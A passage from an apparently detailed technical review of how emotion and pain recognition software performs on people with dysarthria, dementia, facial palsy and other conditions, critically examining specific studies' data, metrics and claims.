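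Some of the patients may really have been sad. About half of people with dysarthria after a stroke have depression or anxiety, according to *Facial Expression Annotation and Analytics for Dysarthria Severity Classification* (2026), and depression can flatten and slow speech. If people with more severe dysarthria are also more often depressed, the label "sad" may sometimes describe the speaker correctly even when the sentence is neutral. A mood questionnaire on the day of the recording would help show how often this happens.

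Still, mood seems unlikely to explain why the same model labels 76% of commands sad when the voice is monotonous and 48% when it is livelier. If the pattern also holds as one person's disease progresses, a tool that tracks mood from the voice would show growing sadness in a patient whose mood hadn't changed.

### Fine-tuning and a description of the voice

Narain and colleagues tried two repairs. For the first, they gave transcripts of the patients' spontaneous answers to GPT-4o, which rated the valence of each from 1 to 5. They used these ratings as labels to fine-tune a version of Odyssey that predicts valence from audio. They then tested it on recordings from outside the training set by correlating its predictions with GPT-4o's ratings:

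| Speech | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| More intelligible | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Less intelligible | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Less monopitch | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| More monopitch | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Switchboard (typical voices) | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Fine-tuning improved the model's results for every group of patients and didn't worsen its results on typical voices. But the gap between clear and unclear speakers shrank only from 0.29 to 0.25. With a correlation of 0.31, the model's predictions account for only about 10% of the variation in the text ratings. The paper misprints some of the confidence intervals, including one of 0.08 to 0.14 for a correlation of 0.22, so readers can't tell how certain the improvement is for the least intelligible speech.

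The team did not test whether this training stops a model from labelling neutral sentences as sad. They fine-tuned the valence model, but those errors came from a separate version of Odyssey.

For the second repair, the researchers added a description of the speaker's voice to the prompt. It told GPT-4o-audio-preview that the voice was harsher, more monotonous or less intelligible than typical speech, whichever applied, and asked it to take this into account. The share of neutral answers rose from 51% to 53% on one kind of read speech and from 78% to 81% on the other. The paper labels both results "commands", but the lower pair fits the read sentences. If so, the description closed 2 points of a 40-point gap with typical voices on sentences, and 3 points of a 10-point gap on commands. A clinic would also need someone to rate each patient's voice first, which is a lot of work for such a small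 gain.

### What labels from transcripts can validate

GPT-4o rated the transcripts without the audio, so a harsh or flat voice couldn't bias its ratings directly. Comparing another model's ratings with these can therefore help show whether the voice interferes with that model's emotion recognition. Odyssey agreed with GPT-4o's ratings far less for less intelligible speakers than for clear ones, even though the samples had similar word counts across intelligibility levels. The most likely explanation is that Odyssey performs poorly on unclear speech.

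Transcript labels can't show whether a model interprets tone of voice correctly. Jeong and colleagues had people describe a picture in which children steal cookies. One speaker talked of the kids "robbing" the jar in a flat, factual tone, and the annotators agreed to label the sentence neutral. A program that rates only the text might well treat "robbing" as negative. It would also miss distress audible only in the voice. A model that agreed perfectly with transcript labels would repeat these errors, and would be of little use to a clinic that wants to know what the voice adds.

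The gains from fine-tuning are hard to interpret for the same reason. The model may have got better at recognizing words in unusual speech. If the same questions came up in training and testing, it may also have learned which of the project's questions people tend to answer cheerfully. The correlation rose by 0.07 for speakers with little monopitch and by 0.08 for those with more, so learning to handle flat voices probably explains little of the gain.

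The labels are also imperfect. When Narain and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings of written text, the correlation was 0.78 for valence but only 0.44 for arousal. The weak arousal labels may partly explain why Odyssey's arousal predictions agreed poorly with the text however severe the patients' speech problems were.

Transcript-based scores are more convincing when researchers check them against a separate measurement. *Detecting neuropsychiatric fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease using patients' own words* (2025) describes such a check with 33 patients, recorded both while their medication was working and while it was not. A language model predicted scores for neuropsychiatric state from the patients' words, and these had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the patients' actual scores. This correlation is strong, but the model could also tell the two medication states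 apart with 98% accuracy. If patients scored very differently in the two states, recognising the state would be enough to produce much of the correlation.

Garbey and colleagues had less success with ALS. They gave transcripts of clinic visits to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and asked how anxious each patient was about breathing, mobility, nutrition and money. When they repeated the request a few days later, the models' scores changed by about as much as they differed from the neurologist's. The scores are therefore too inconsistent to use as labels for validating other measures.

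A difference between groups is even weaker evidence. In *Automated analysis of natural speech reveals emotional alterations in multiple sclerosis*, Mašková, Šubert and colleagues found more anger in transcripts of 120 patients' monologues than in those of 120 healthy people. This shows that the patients chose different words, which could reflect what they talked about as much as how they felt.

### Recordings with human emotion labels

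The reference emotion in the DEED recordings doesn't depend on the text. Three people with Parkinson's disease and the woman with cerebral palsy watched short film clips and then read sentences in a requested emotion. The makers call the method "elicited", but the speakers knew which emotion to express, so these are acted data.

Twenty-two listeners then chose among six emotions and neutral. They were right 40% to 56% of the time for the speakers with Parkinson's disease, compared with 51% to 64% for typical speakers. For the woman with cerebral palsy, they were right 23% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always answered "neutral" (25%). They heard most of her sentences as sad or neutral.

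In an earlier paper, *Recognising Emotions in Dysarthric Speech Using Typical Speech Data*, Alhinti, Cunningham and Christensen (2020) trained simple classifiers on typical speakers and tested them on the same four people. With four classes, accuracy reached 78% for a woman with mild dysarthria from Parkinson's disease, well above the 60% average for typical speakers, so a diagnosis alone doesn't mean a model will fail. The same training data led to different errors with different patients. The classifiers mostly misclassified neutral sentences as sad, but the one trained on women often classified the neutral speech of the woman with cerebral palsy as happy.

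*Design, construction and evaluation of emotional multimodal pathological speech database* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes recordings of 39 Chinese patients with dysarthria and 29 people without it. Automatic recognition of four emotions was 60% accurate for the patients and 78% for the others. The patients may have expressed the emotions less distinctly, so the gap may not be entirely due to the software.

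*Emotion-Aware Dysarthric Speech Reconstruction* (Attaluri, Mamidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher score, 97.46% accuracy for a fine-tuned model. Five linguists labelled more than 2,000 samples and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.73. But the team had extended a small collection of real dysarthric speech with sentences written by GPT-4 and spoken by a speech synthesiser set to sound slurred. The paper gives no separate score for real patients. A synthesiser may produce each emotion much more regularly than a person with ALS does, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a clinic.

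The study illustrates how transcription errors can distort emotion labels based on transcripts. In one example, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed "I won the prize!" as "I one the rice," which a program would have no reason to label happy.

Jeong and colleagues' 2026 collection contains speech from real patients, but they have Alzheimer's disease, which mainly affects memory and language. The team could not settle on a label for 137 of the 752 patient utterances, compared with nine of 740 from healthy people. The patients' unresolved utterances were quieter, lower and flatter than their other speech, which suggests a lack of vocal cues makes labelling harder. However, the two counts aren't directly comparable, because the team used labels from five people for each patient utterance but from only three for each of the others, after excluding a fourth annotator whose labels differed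 too much.

The labelling rules also weaken the finding that patients expressed emotion three times as often as healthy people (16.9% of labelled utterances, compared with 5.7%). If "neutral" tied with an emotion, the utterance got the emotional label. Five annotators can tie two against two, with the fifth choosing something else, but three annotators can't produce a two-way tie. So the rule could add emotional labels for patients that it would rarely add for healthy people.

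Two experienced annotators said they had listened for changes from each speaker's usual way of talking. A model could do something similar if it had neutral recordings of the same patient, though that may not be enough when dysarthria is severe. The DEED listeners heard two neutral sentences from each speaker before they began, but still recognised few of the emotions the woman with cerebral palsy was trying to express.

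## Facial measurement in older adults with dementia

Dementia can leave people unable to say reliably whether they are in pain, so carers have to look for signs of it in their faces. The disease does not seem to change those signs much. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (Prkachin and Hammal, 2021) cites a review of 37 studies in which the same few facial movements distinguished pain from no pain whether or not people were cognitively impaired. These movements include lowering the brow, tightening the muscles around the eyes, wrinkling the nose or raising the upper lip, and opening the mouth.

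Learning to code these movements by hand with FACS takes about 100 hours, and coding each minute of video takes roughly 100 minutes. No care home could do this routinely, but software could if it measured these faces accurately.

### How an early error spreads

Such software usually works in four steps. It finds the face and crops the image around it, then places landmarks at points such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lips. It uses the landmarks and the texture of the skin to estimate which action units are present, then infers a state such as pain from the action units. Some pain detectors learn directly from the image, without landmarks or action units, but they still have to find the face.

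An error in cropping the face can make the later expression classification unreliable. *Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) tested five recent expression classifiers on studio portraits of healthy adults. When a margin of 30% of the detected box's size was added around the face, the accuracy of three classifiers on young faces fell by between 26 and 44 percentage points, and two of those three no longer recognised any happy faces. The accuracy of the other two, which were trained on a different collection of photographs, changed by only about five points.

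Landmark errors are harder to notice, because the resulting measurements can look plausible. Guarin, Dempster and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of Orofacial Kinematics in Parkinson's Disease*, filmed eight patients and 12 healthy people repeating "Buy Bobby a Puppy". They measured the distance between a landmark on the upper lip and one on the lower lip. During the sentence, this distance varied by 1.2 times its resting value in healthy people and 0.91 times in patients.

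Suppose a healthy person's two lip landmarks are 10 pixels apart at rest and the distance varies by 12 pixels during the sentence, which gives 12/10 = 1.2. If the software always puts the lower landmark 3 pixels too low, the variation is still 12 pixels, but the resting distance becomes 13 and the result is 12/13 = 0.92, a typical patient's score. Speeds are even more sensitive to error, because at 30 frames a second, a landmark that jumps by one pixel between frames adds a false speed of 30 pixels a second.

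### Landmark errors in people with dementia

Taati, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations*, tested facial-analysis software on 86 older adults, of whom 44 were cognitively healthy and 42 had dementia and lived in long-term care. The team chose them from a group of 102, with an average age of 79, because good images of them were available. Software that locates facial landmarks did worse on the people with dementia than on the healthy group.

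Most of the same researchers then tested seven landmark tools on the same people. For this larger comparison, Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues, in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, used videos of each person lying on a bed, first at rest and then while a physiotherapist guided them through movements to find painful areas. One camera filmed from the front and two from the sides. The team took eight frontal images of each person, one at rest and seven chosen to cover the levels of pain that the person showed. Annotators marked 68 landmarks on each image by hand, and the team compared the software's points with theirs:

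error = √(average squared distance between the software's points and the hand-marked points) / diagonal of the face

An image counted as a success if the error was below 5%. This is a generous limit, because on a face measuring 20 cm from corner to corner it allows an error of almost one centimetre, which is larger than many facial movements. The table shows the percentage of successes for the tools as released, and for four of them after the team trained them on images from this group, always leaving out the person being tested.

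| Tool | Healthy, as released | Dementia, as released | Healthy, retrained | Dementia, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAM | 87.8 | 71.7 | 94.3 | 83.9 |
| CLNF | 71.9 | 63.4 | 87.8 | 75.9 |
| CFSS | 80.1 | 65.8 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
| FAN-2D | 81.5 | 61.9 | 96.0 | 90.2 |
| FAN-3D | 71.9 | 50.6 | – | – |
| MDM | 91.8 | 70.2 | – | – |
| PRNet | 76.1 | 64.3 | – | – |

As released, the seven tools succeeded on average on 80% of the images of healthy people and 64% of the images of people with dementia, and every tool did worse on the dementia images. The paper gives p-values below 0.001 for all seven, but these are too low because the test treats 688 images of 86 people as independent. All seven tools were also tested on the same images, so a few very difficult faces could have lowered every tool's score.

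Asgarian and colleagues report larger gaps around the mouth, eyes and nose than around the brows and jaw across their error curves as a whole. At the 5% limit, however, the average gap was largest for the brows, at about 12 points, compared with 10 for the mouth. The brows were also hard to locate on healthy faces, with a success rate of 63%. Locating them matters because a lowered brow is one of the main signs of pain.

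### What retraining recovered

The team concludes that retraining improves results for both groups but cannot reduce the gap between them. In their own table, however, fine-tuning one tool, FAN-2D, cut the gap from 19.6 points to 5.8. The fine-tuned version also did better on people with dementia than the released version had done on healthy people.

The released version of FAN-2D failed on 38% of images of people with dementia and 18% of images of healthy people. Fine-tuning reduced these rates to 10% and 4%, but the model was still more than twice as likely to fail on an image of a person with dementia. For a care home, the fall from 38% to 10% is probably more important than the remaining relative difference.

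Retraining doesn't always help. CFSS became much worse for everyone, perhaps because 688 images were too few to retrain it from scratch. Adding other collections, including one of people with shoulder pain, changed the success rates a lot but left a significant gap in nearly every combination the team tried.

### Facial palsy, ALS and stroke

Other conditions that affect the face also increase landmark errors. In facial palsy, the muscles on one side of the face are weak or paralysed, so a smile may lift only one corner of the mouth. *Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy* (Guarin, Yunusova and colleagues, 2019) tested a popular landmark tool on photographs of ten patients and ten healthy people, each making eight expressions. The study divided the error by the distance between the eyes instead of the face diagonal, so its percentages aren't comparable with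 the dementia figures.

The average error in placing landmarks was 8.56% of the distance between the eyes for patients and 7.09% for healthy people, or about 5.1 mm and 4.3 mm if the eyes are 6 cm apart. The team then retrained the tool on 1,440 photographs of 180 other patients, and the error fell to 6.03% for patients and 6.87% for healthy people. Some of the gain for patients could have come from learning where these clinicians tend to place landmarks, but that should have reduced the error for healthy people too, and it barely fell.

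Retraining removed the gap in facial palsy, but a gap remained in dementia. This may be because a clinical photographer took the palsy pictures from the front, in good light, while the dementia images come from videos of people being moved about on a bed. The palsy result is also less certain because its test included only ten patients.

For ALS and stroke, the main evidence comes from Toronto NeuroFace, a public collection of 261 videos. According to *A systemic review of facial expression recognition (FER) in stroke*, it shows 11 people with ALS, 14 who had had a stroke and 11 healthy people doing set tasks such as smiling broadly or blowing. In *A New Dataset for Facial Motion Analysis in Individuals With Neurological Disorders* (2021), the collection's makers describe marking landmarks on more than 3,300 frames and testing several existing tools. The tools made larger errors on both patient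 groups than on healthy people of the same age. Mǎcelaru, Chiuzbǎian and Pop point out that this happened even though the recording set-up was standardised and the patients' impairment was only mild to moderate.

### Age, head pose or the illness

Age is the least likely explanation for the gap in dementia, because both groups were old. It can't be excluded entirely, since Asgarian and colleagues don't give each group's average age, and the care-home residents may have been older. Wang used a landmark network from the same research as FAN-2D. In healthy adults aged 19 to 80, the network's confidence was about the same at all ages. Its landmarks also varied by similar amounts between two neutral portraits of the same person, whatever the person's age. This check would miss any error that the network repeated in both portraits.

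Head pose is a more plausible explanation for the gap between the groups. In healthy people, the four tools that Asgarian and colleagues tested on side views succeeded on 79% of frontal images but only 39% of side views. The two tests used different sets of landmarks, but the drop is far larger than the gap between the groups. The researchers rotated the frontal images to make each face upright. This corrects a sideways tilt, but not a head that is partly turned away or a chin resting on the chest. If people with dementia were in those positions more often, pose could account for much of the gap. Comparing only images with similar head angles would test this.

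The illness itself probably also contributes, because in NeuroFace, under standard recording conditions, errors are larger for patients than for healthy people of the same age. But those patients had ALS or stroke, which can weaken facial muscles directly, and dementia need not do so. The errors in dementia may therefore come from a mixture of the disease, how people hold their heads, and the rooms where researchers filmed them. The hand-marked points could also be less accurate on these faces, which would make even a perfect tool appear to make more errors.

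### FaceReader on faces in pain

Good landmarks are useful only if the software can also identify facial movements. Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain*, compared FaceReader 7 with two certified FACS coders on 400 five-second videos of 40 healthy adults. A device heated each person's lower leg to 3°C above their pain threshold. The team checked whether FaceReader reported the same action units as the coders at any point in each video, regardless of their strength.

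Besides recall, the team measured precision (how often a detection was correct) and combined the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Across 20 action units, average recall was 36%, precision 43% and F1 0.32. Results for some of the movements linked to pain were:

| Movement | Found by coders | Found by FaceReader | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the brow | 393 | 300 | 63% | 67% |
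| Raising the cheeks | 174 | 31 | 15% | 67% |
| Tightening the eyelids | 252 | 154 | 36% | 44% |
| Parting the lips | 195 | 99 | 46% | 74% |
| Closing the eyes | 56 | 136 | 71% | 19% |

These columns don't fully agree. For the lowered brow, both should give the same number of correct detections, but 63% of 393 is 248 and 67% of 300 is 201. The counts may include repeated movements within a video. The larger failures don't depend on the exact percentages, though. FaceReader reported raised cheeks 31 times, while the coders found them 174 times. It also reported closed eyes more than twice as often as the coders did, possibly because it counted blinks.

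Earlier studies of FaceReader, mostly with young actors posing emotions in good light, had found a recall of around 75% and an F1 of about 0.65. The people, the expressions and the recordings all changed, so we can't attribute the whole drop to posing. But the heat test was easy in some ways. The team chose the 40 from a group of 126, leaving out 44 people whose faces didn't react consistently to the heat. They also left out 17 whose glasses or hair hid part of the face, though many care home residents wear glasses.

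FaceReader's precision was significantly lower for older faces than for younger ones (p = 0.022, a medium effect), while recall and F1 did not differ reliably. The older group was aged 40 to 65, with an average age of 52, and nobody had dementia. The researchers suspect that very old faces would reduce performance more clearly.

They conclude that FaceReader is "at best" semiautomatic, and that a human observer must check its output before anyone relies on it to assess pain. They also note that it tends to miss movements, which is the worse kind of error for screening. When it misses a movement, no alarm calls a nurse to check on the patient.

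Lautenbacher and colleagues compare their FaceReader result with Taati and colleagues' action-unit results for two other programs, OpenFace and Affdex, in older adults in pain. They put those programs' agreement with human coders at 0.3 to 0.4, about the same as FaceReader's. If the figures are comparable, action-unit software was already poor at measuring real pain in healthy, middle-aged people, and removing the extra errors caused by dementia would not have made it reliable.

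### Software tested in 2025 and 2026

The tools in these studies are now old, but there is little newer evidence on patients. Wang's November 2026 study is the most thorough recent test of older faces, although its participants were healthy people posing expressions. All five classifiers were 11.7 to 15.2 points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31. Human raters were also less accurate on the older faces, but only by 8.6 points.

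Two of the models labelled 62% of older people's neutral faces as sad or angry, so a care-home monitoring system built on them could report distress in residents who were simply resting. Retraining only the final layer helped, as it had with children's faces in Hallmen and colleagues' tests. A layer trained on 36 older people correctly classified 83% to 94% of other older people's portraits, compared with 74% to 88% for a layer trained on 36 young people. Nobody in this experiment had dementia or was filmed while moving, so retraining may help less in a care home.

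Several new projects involve facial palsy. *AI-Based Angle Map Analysis of Facial Asymmetry in Peripheral Facial Palsy*, published in April 2026, measures asymmetry with a 478-landmark model, and its results had a moderate to strong association with a clinical severity score. That suggests the landmarks are good enough to rank patients roughly by severity, but it doesn't show how accurately the model places them. *Real-Time, Objective Assessment of Facial Paralysis Using a Mobile Tool (FaceADE)*, from July 2026, compares 20 patients, aged 53 on average, with ten members of the study team, aged 30 on average, so any difference between the groups could be due to age. The University of Jena's *Probing Bias in Facial Expression AI* reports, from tests on healthy people and palsy patients, that sex, age and facial symmetry all skew the output of current expression classifiers.

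None of these studies measured landmark or action-unit errors in people with dementia, so the 2019 comparison is still the most direct evidence. Such recordings are hard to get because long-term care homes are often understaffed and have little incentive to take part in research (*SynPain*, 2025). But checking a new tool would take much less data than building one. Researchers could mark landmarks by hand on a few images of each of several dozen residents, record the head angle, and compare the tool's errors with those for healthy people of the same age filmed in the same rooms.

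## Pain detectors built for people with dementia

Some of the researchers who measured landmark errors in people with dementia have also built a pain detector for care homes. Their group, based mainly in Toronto and at the University of Regina, trained it partly on recordings of residents with severe dementia and has since tested it live on healthy volunteers. According to the University of Auckland's *AI may miss the mark for older adults* (2026), a review found that nearly 76% of AI tools for assessing and managing pain in older adults were still at the proof-of-concept stage. One exception is PainChek, a commercial app that many care homes already use, but it leaves most of the assessment to a carer.

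### What the pain index measures

The Canadian detector tries to reproduce a score that trained coders give to a face, the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Index (PSPI). The index combines six action units:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

AU4 is a lowered brow, AU6 raised cheeks, AU7 tightened eyelids, AU9 a wrinkled nose and AU10 a raised upper lip. Coders rate each from 0 to 5. AU43, closed eyes, is 0 or 1. Where the formula has "max", only the stronger of the two movements counts, so the highest possible score is 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 16. Suppose a resident's eyes are closed and a coder rates the brow 3, the cheeks 2, the eyelids 4, the nose 0 and the upper lip 1. The score is 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 9.

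The index measures how much pain a face shows, which can differ a lot from how much a person feels. *Unobtrusive Pain Monitoring in Older Adults with Dementia* (Rezaei, Moturu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the detector, gives figures for about 130 people with a painful shoulder who went through 16 movement tests and rated their worst pain in each. The correlation between their ratings and the index ranged from 0.13 to 0.46 and averaged about 0.3. The index correlated much more strongly with the ratings of an observer who watched the videos, at 0.53 to 0.76. *Pain in 3D* (2025), a paper on computer-generated pain faces, describes the index as strongly correlated with people's own pain reports, but these figures don't support that.

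Even software that reproduced the coders' scores perfectly would therefore account for only about a tenth of the variation in the pain these people reported. The index may do better in people with dementia. Prkachin and Hammal cite a study in which patients with dementia showed stronger facial reactions to pain than other people did. It is hard to check whether the index does better when patients can no longer report their pain reliably.

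The detector also needs a cut-off for deciding when to call a nurse. Rezaei and colleagues counted a score of 2 or more as pain. They based this on the observer's ratings, because the patients' own ratings gave cut-offs ranging from 1 to 7.

### The benchmark and the Regina recordings

Most research on detecting pain by camera uses two public collections, BioVid and the UNBC-McMaster Shoulder Pain Expression Archive. The public part of UNBC-McMaster shows 25 people with a shoulder injury making painful and painless movements. They face the camera in good light, and coders have scored all 48,391 frames. By 2019, one team had reported a correlation of 0.92 between its software's scores and the coders'.

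Some scores on this benchmark are hard to reproduce. When Rezaei and colleagues rebuilt an earlier model with a published correlation of 0.78, they got 0.48. They think the original team tested it on a selection where each level of pain was about equally common. In the full recordings, strong pain is rare, with fewer than two frames scoring above 5 for every 100 that score below 2. More examples of severe pain would help, but *Pain in 3D* points out that researchers can't ethically provoke it to film it.

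Asgarian and colleagues took their images for the landmark tests from the Regina recordings. Coders scored videos of 95 older adults, 47 cognitively healthy and 48 with severe dementia. The healthy people were 75.5 years old on average and the people with dementia 82.5, so age could explain part of any difference between the groups. Strong pain is even rarer in these recordings than in UNBC-McMaster.

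Nobody in either collection was acting, so a drop in scores from one to the other must have to do with the people, how researchers filmed them, or how much pain they showed.

### Comparing a face with the same face at rest

An older person's resting face can look pained because deep lines between the eyebrows resemble a lowered brow. Human coders adjust to each person's resting face before they judge a movement, and Rezaei and colleagues designed their detector to do the same.

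The software first finds the face and uses 68 landmarks to redraw it upright and facing forwards. Landmark errors, which are more common in people with dementia, can distort the redrawn face. These errors were so bad when people turned their heads that the team trained a filter to discard faces in profile. Together, the filter and the face finder removed 35% of the Regina frames, and the published scores apply only to the rest. A resident who turns away in pain might go unnoticed unless another camera has a better view.

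The neural network then receives two images of the same person, a reference frame and a target frame. Its first layer processes each image separately and subtracts one result from the other. The remaining layers estimate how much higher the pain index is in the target than in the reference. In testing, the team always used reference frames with a pain index of 0, so the estimated difference was the detector's score for the target. They averaged the estimates from five reference frames to make the score steadier.

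Training on pairs of frames also gets more examples out of a small collection. The average person in UNBC-McMaster appears in 1,936 frames, which can form almost 1.9 million pairs. Most of those pairs are near copies of one another, so they help much less than 1.9 million distinct examples would.

The best evidence for comparing a face with itself comes from training the same network on pairs of frames from different people, then still testing it on pairs from the same person. The correlation with the coders fell from 0.48 to 0.32 for people with dementia and from 0.58 to 0.36 for healthy older adults. A cruder adjustment, subtracting each person's average face from every image, helped mainly the healthy older adults. When the team tried it with another network, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50 for that group, but only from 0.31 to 0.33 for people with dementia.

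Rezaei and colleagues suggest taking the reference picture when a resident moves into a care home, but in their tests a human coder had confirmed that every reference face showed no pain. If a new resident's brow is already lowered to 2 because of a bad hip and later reaches 4, the detector would report a rise of 2 when the true score was 4. Such cases could be common. In *It only hurts when I move*, Burack, Mak and colleagues (2025) studied 103 residents of US nursing homes with moderate to severe cognitive impairment, and 95% of them had chronic pain.

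### Training on distorted images

The team's other idea, contrastive training, teaches the network to treat real faces differently from distorted images. The team made the distorted images by flipping and warping the training images until they no longer looked like upright faces. These images still contain natural details such as skin texture.

The method works on the network's last layer. By that point the network has reduced its input to a list of 200 numbers, f. Each output, such as the pain index, has its own list of 200 weights, w. The layer multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which is equivalent to:

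output = length of f × length of w × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in a 200-dimensional space. If the arrows are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and so is the output. The team added a penalty to the training:

penalty = average over all outputs of ( |cos θ| for the distorted image − |cos θ| for the real one )

The network lowers this penalty by pushing distorted images towards right angles, where they produce no output, and pushing real faces away from right angles. The team multiplied the penalty by 0.05 and added it to the usual squared error. Presumably the network learns to rely less on details that survive the warping, such as wrinkled skin or a fold in a pillow, and more on the arrangement of facial features.

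Contrastive training raised the correlation for people with dementia from 0.42 to 0.48. It made no difference for healthy older adults and lowered the result on UNBC-McMaster from 0.71 to 0.69. A researcher who tested it only on UNBC-McMaster would probably have dropped it.

### How closely the detector matched human coders

The team tested the detector only on people it had not seen in training. A second coder also scored the videos of 25 people from Regina, which gives a realistic upper limit. The F1 scores are for the yes-or-no decision about pain:

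| | Dementia | Healthy older adults | UNBC-McMaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, single frames | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Correlation, 20 seconds | 0.82 | 0.70 | – |
| Second coder's correlation, single frames | 0.91 | 0.91 | – |
| Second coder's correlation, 20 seconds | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
| F1, single frames | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| F1, 20 seconds | 0.63 | 0.75 | – |
| Second coder's F1, single frames | 0.74 | 0.90 | – |
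| Second coder's F1, 20 seconds | 0.87 | 0.90 | – |

On single frames, the detector did worst on people with dementia, the group it was built for. Rezaei and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of distinguishing pain in these people's faces. The second coder's correlations were equally high in both groups, which gives that explanation little support. But the coder's F1 was lower for people with dementia, so the boundary between pain and no pain does seem harder to place on their faces. Faulty facial landmarks could also be responsible, since they distort the image before the network processes it but don't affect a human coder.

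The team also took the highest score in each 20-second stretch of video. This suits a care home, where staff don't need to time a wince to a fifteenth of a second. The correlation for people with dementia rose to 0.82. Longer windows closed the gap with healthy people on this measure, as the team concludes, but F1 was still 12 points lower for people with dementia.

F1 over 20 seconds is also a weak test of the method. OpenFace, a free program used for comparison, scored 0.64 on the people with dementia, slightly more than the new detector, although its correlation was only 0.42. Longer windows are more likely to contain some pain, which alone makes a high F1 easier to reach. If 46% of the windows contained pain, a program that raised an alarm every time would score 2 × 0.46 / 1.46 = 0.63.

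The high correlation and the mediocre F1 may both be accurate. A detector can rank strong pain well above mild pain and still often be wrong about whether a faint expression scores 1 or 2. If so, staff could trust its strongest alarms more than the absence of an alarm.

The network has a separate pain output for each of the three groups, and the team tried every output on every group:

| Faces tested | Dementia output | Healthy older adults output | UNBC-McMaster output |
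|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Healthy older adults | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| UNBC-McMaster | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

(The labels in the table suggest the opposite arrangement, but this one fits the paper's text.) All three outputs did well on the benchmark and much worse on people with dementia, so the Regina videos are harder for this network whichever output it uses.

The top right figure, 0.48, does not prove that training on shoulder patients carries over to dementia, because the three outputs share every layer except the last, and those shared layers had learned from all three groups, including other people with dementia. A test of transfer would train the whole network on UNBC-McMaster alone and then run it on the Regina videos. The paper's closest test is of OpenFace, which the team used as released. It reached only 0.18 on single frames for both groups from Regina,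 but there is no matching score on the benchmark, so the size of the drop is unknown.

### Adding generated faces

Recordings of people with dementia are scarce and hard to share, so the group tried making pain faces with an image generator. *SynPain* describes the resulting dataset, SynPAIN, which has two pictures of each of 5,355 invented people aged 20 to 35 or over 75. One picture is neutral, and the other shows the person in pain or doing something else, such as talking or laughing. The dataset cost less than $800 to make.

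As with acted data, the label records what someone asked for, not what anyone felt. Some prompts specified only a person in pain, while others named parts of the expected expression, such as a lowered brow and raised cheeks.

The group checked the pictures with FaceReader. The average estimated pain index was 2.9 for neutral faces, 4.3 for other expressions and 6.7 for pain. This order is correct and, with thousands of pictures, is not due to chance. But neutral faces should average close to 0, and 2.9 is above the cut-off that Rezaei and colleagues used for pain.

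FaceReader is also an odd choice for the SynPAIN check, because an earlier version missed many movements in Lautenbacher and colleagues' test. Rezaei and colleagues tried the program on their own recordings but left out the results because it performed so poorly. In the SynPAIN check, it produced no measurement for 12.4% of the pain pictures, compared with 1.2% of the neutral ones. For pain pictures of Black people, the failure rate was 29.9%. The averages leave out these pictures, which may well include some of the strongest expressions.

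A high score can't show that the generated faces look like those of real people in pain. Some prompts named the movements that make up the index, so the score may mainly reflect how well the generator followed instructions. Trained coders who don't know the prompts could score a few hundred of the generated pictures alongside real ones from Regina and check whether the movements occur together in the same way.

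The group then added the 2,895 older invented people to the real training data and tested the detector on the Regina recordings:

| | Real data only | With generated older faces |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, dementia | 0.396 | 0.419 |
| Average precision, healthy older adults | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| AUROC, dementia | 0.787 | 0.778 |
| AUROC, healthy older adults | 0.763 | 0.779 |

For people with dementia, one of the two measures, AUROC and average precision, improved and the other got worse. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen pain frame a higher score than a randomly chosen frame without pain. To calculate average precision, one ranks all frames from highest to lowest score. For each pain frame, one finds the share of frames from the top of the list through that frame that show pain, then averages these shares. The result depends heavily on the highest-scoring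 frames.

Suppose two of ten frames show pain. If the detector ranks those two first and eighth, average precision is (1/1 + 2/8) / 2 = 0.63. The pain frames rank higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons with the other frames, so AUROC is also 0.63. If the detector ranks them second and third, average precision falls to (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58, but AUROC rises to 14/16, or 0.88. So the generated faces may have made the highest scores more reliable while moving some frames with fainter pain lower in the ranking. That would suit a home worried about false alarms better than one worried about missed pain.

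Both changes may also be noise, because they are small, they come from 48 people with dementia, and the paper gives no confidence intervals or repeated training runs. Scores can differ by more than this between versions of the detector. The real-data version scored 0.787 here, while Prkachin and Hammal give 0.86 for the original detector on people with dementia. The "7.0% relative improvement" in the paper's abstract is the rise in average precision for both groups together, from 0.345 to 0.369.

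SynPAIN may be more useful for finding weaknesses in detectors. The existing detector scored an AUROC of 0.729 on young generated faces but 0.663 on old ones, and 0.749 on women but 0.670 on men. The group treats these gaps as bias in the detector, but they could equally arise because the generator draws pain less clearly on old faces or on men's. Results from networks trained only on the generated faces suggest that the generator is responsible. A network trained only on old faces scored 0.643 on other old faces, while one trained only on young faces scored 0.695 on them. If the old faces showed pain as clearly as the young ones, training on old faces should have worked better.

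### The first live test

Recorded video lets researchers drop bad frames and choose good reference pictures afterwards. Stopyn, Moturu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time evaluation of an automated computer vision system to monitor pain behavior*, tested the detector live. They applied heat in three tasks to older adults living at home and compared the system's scores with those of trained coders.

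The doctoral thesis behind the study, *Real-time Evaluation of an Automated Computer Vision System to Monitor Pain Behaviour* (2024), reports 65 participants. When the score passed a set threshold, the system sent an email and switched on a signal light. At its best, the system matched the coders more closely than it had on recorded video, and it did better on intense expressions than on subtle ones.

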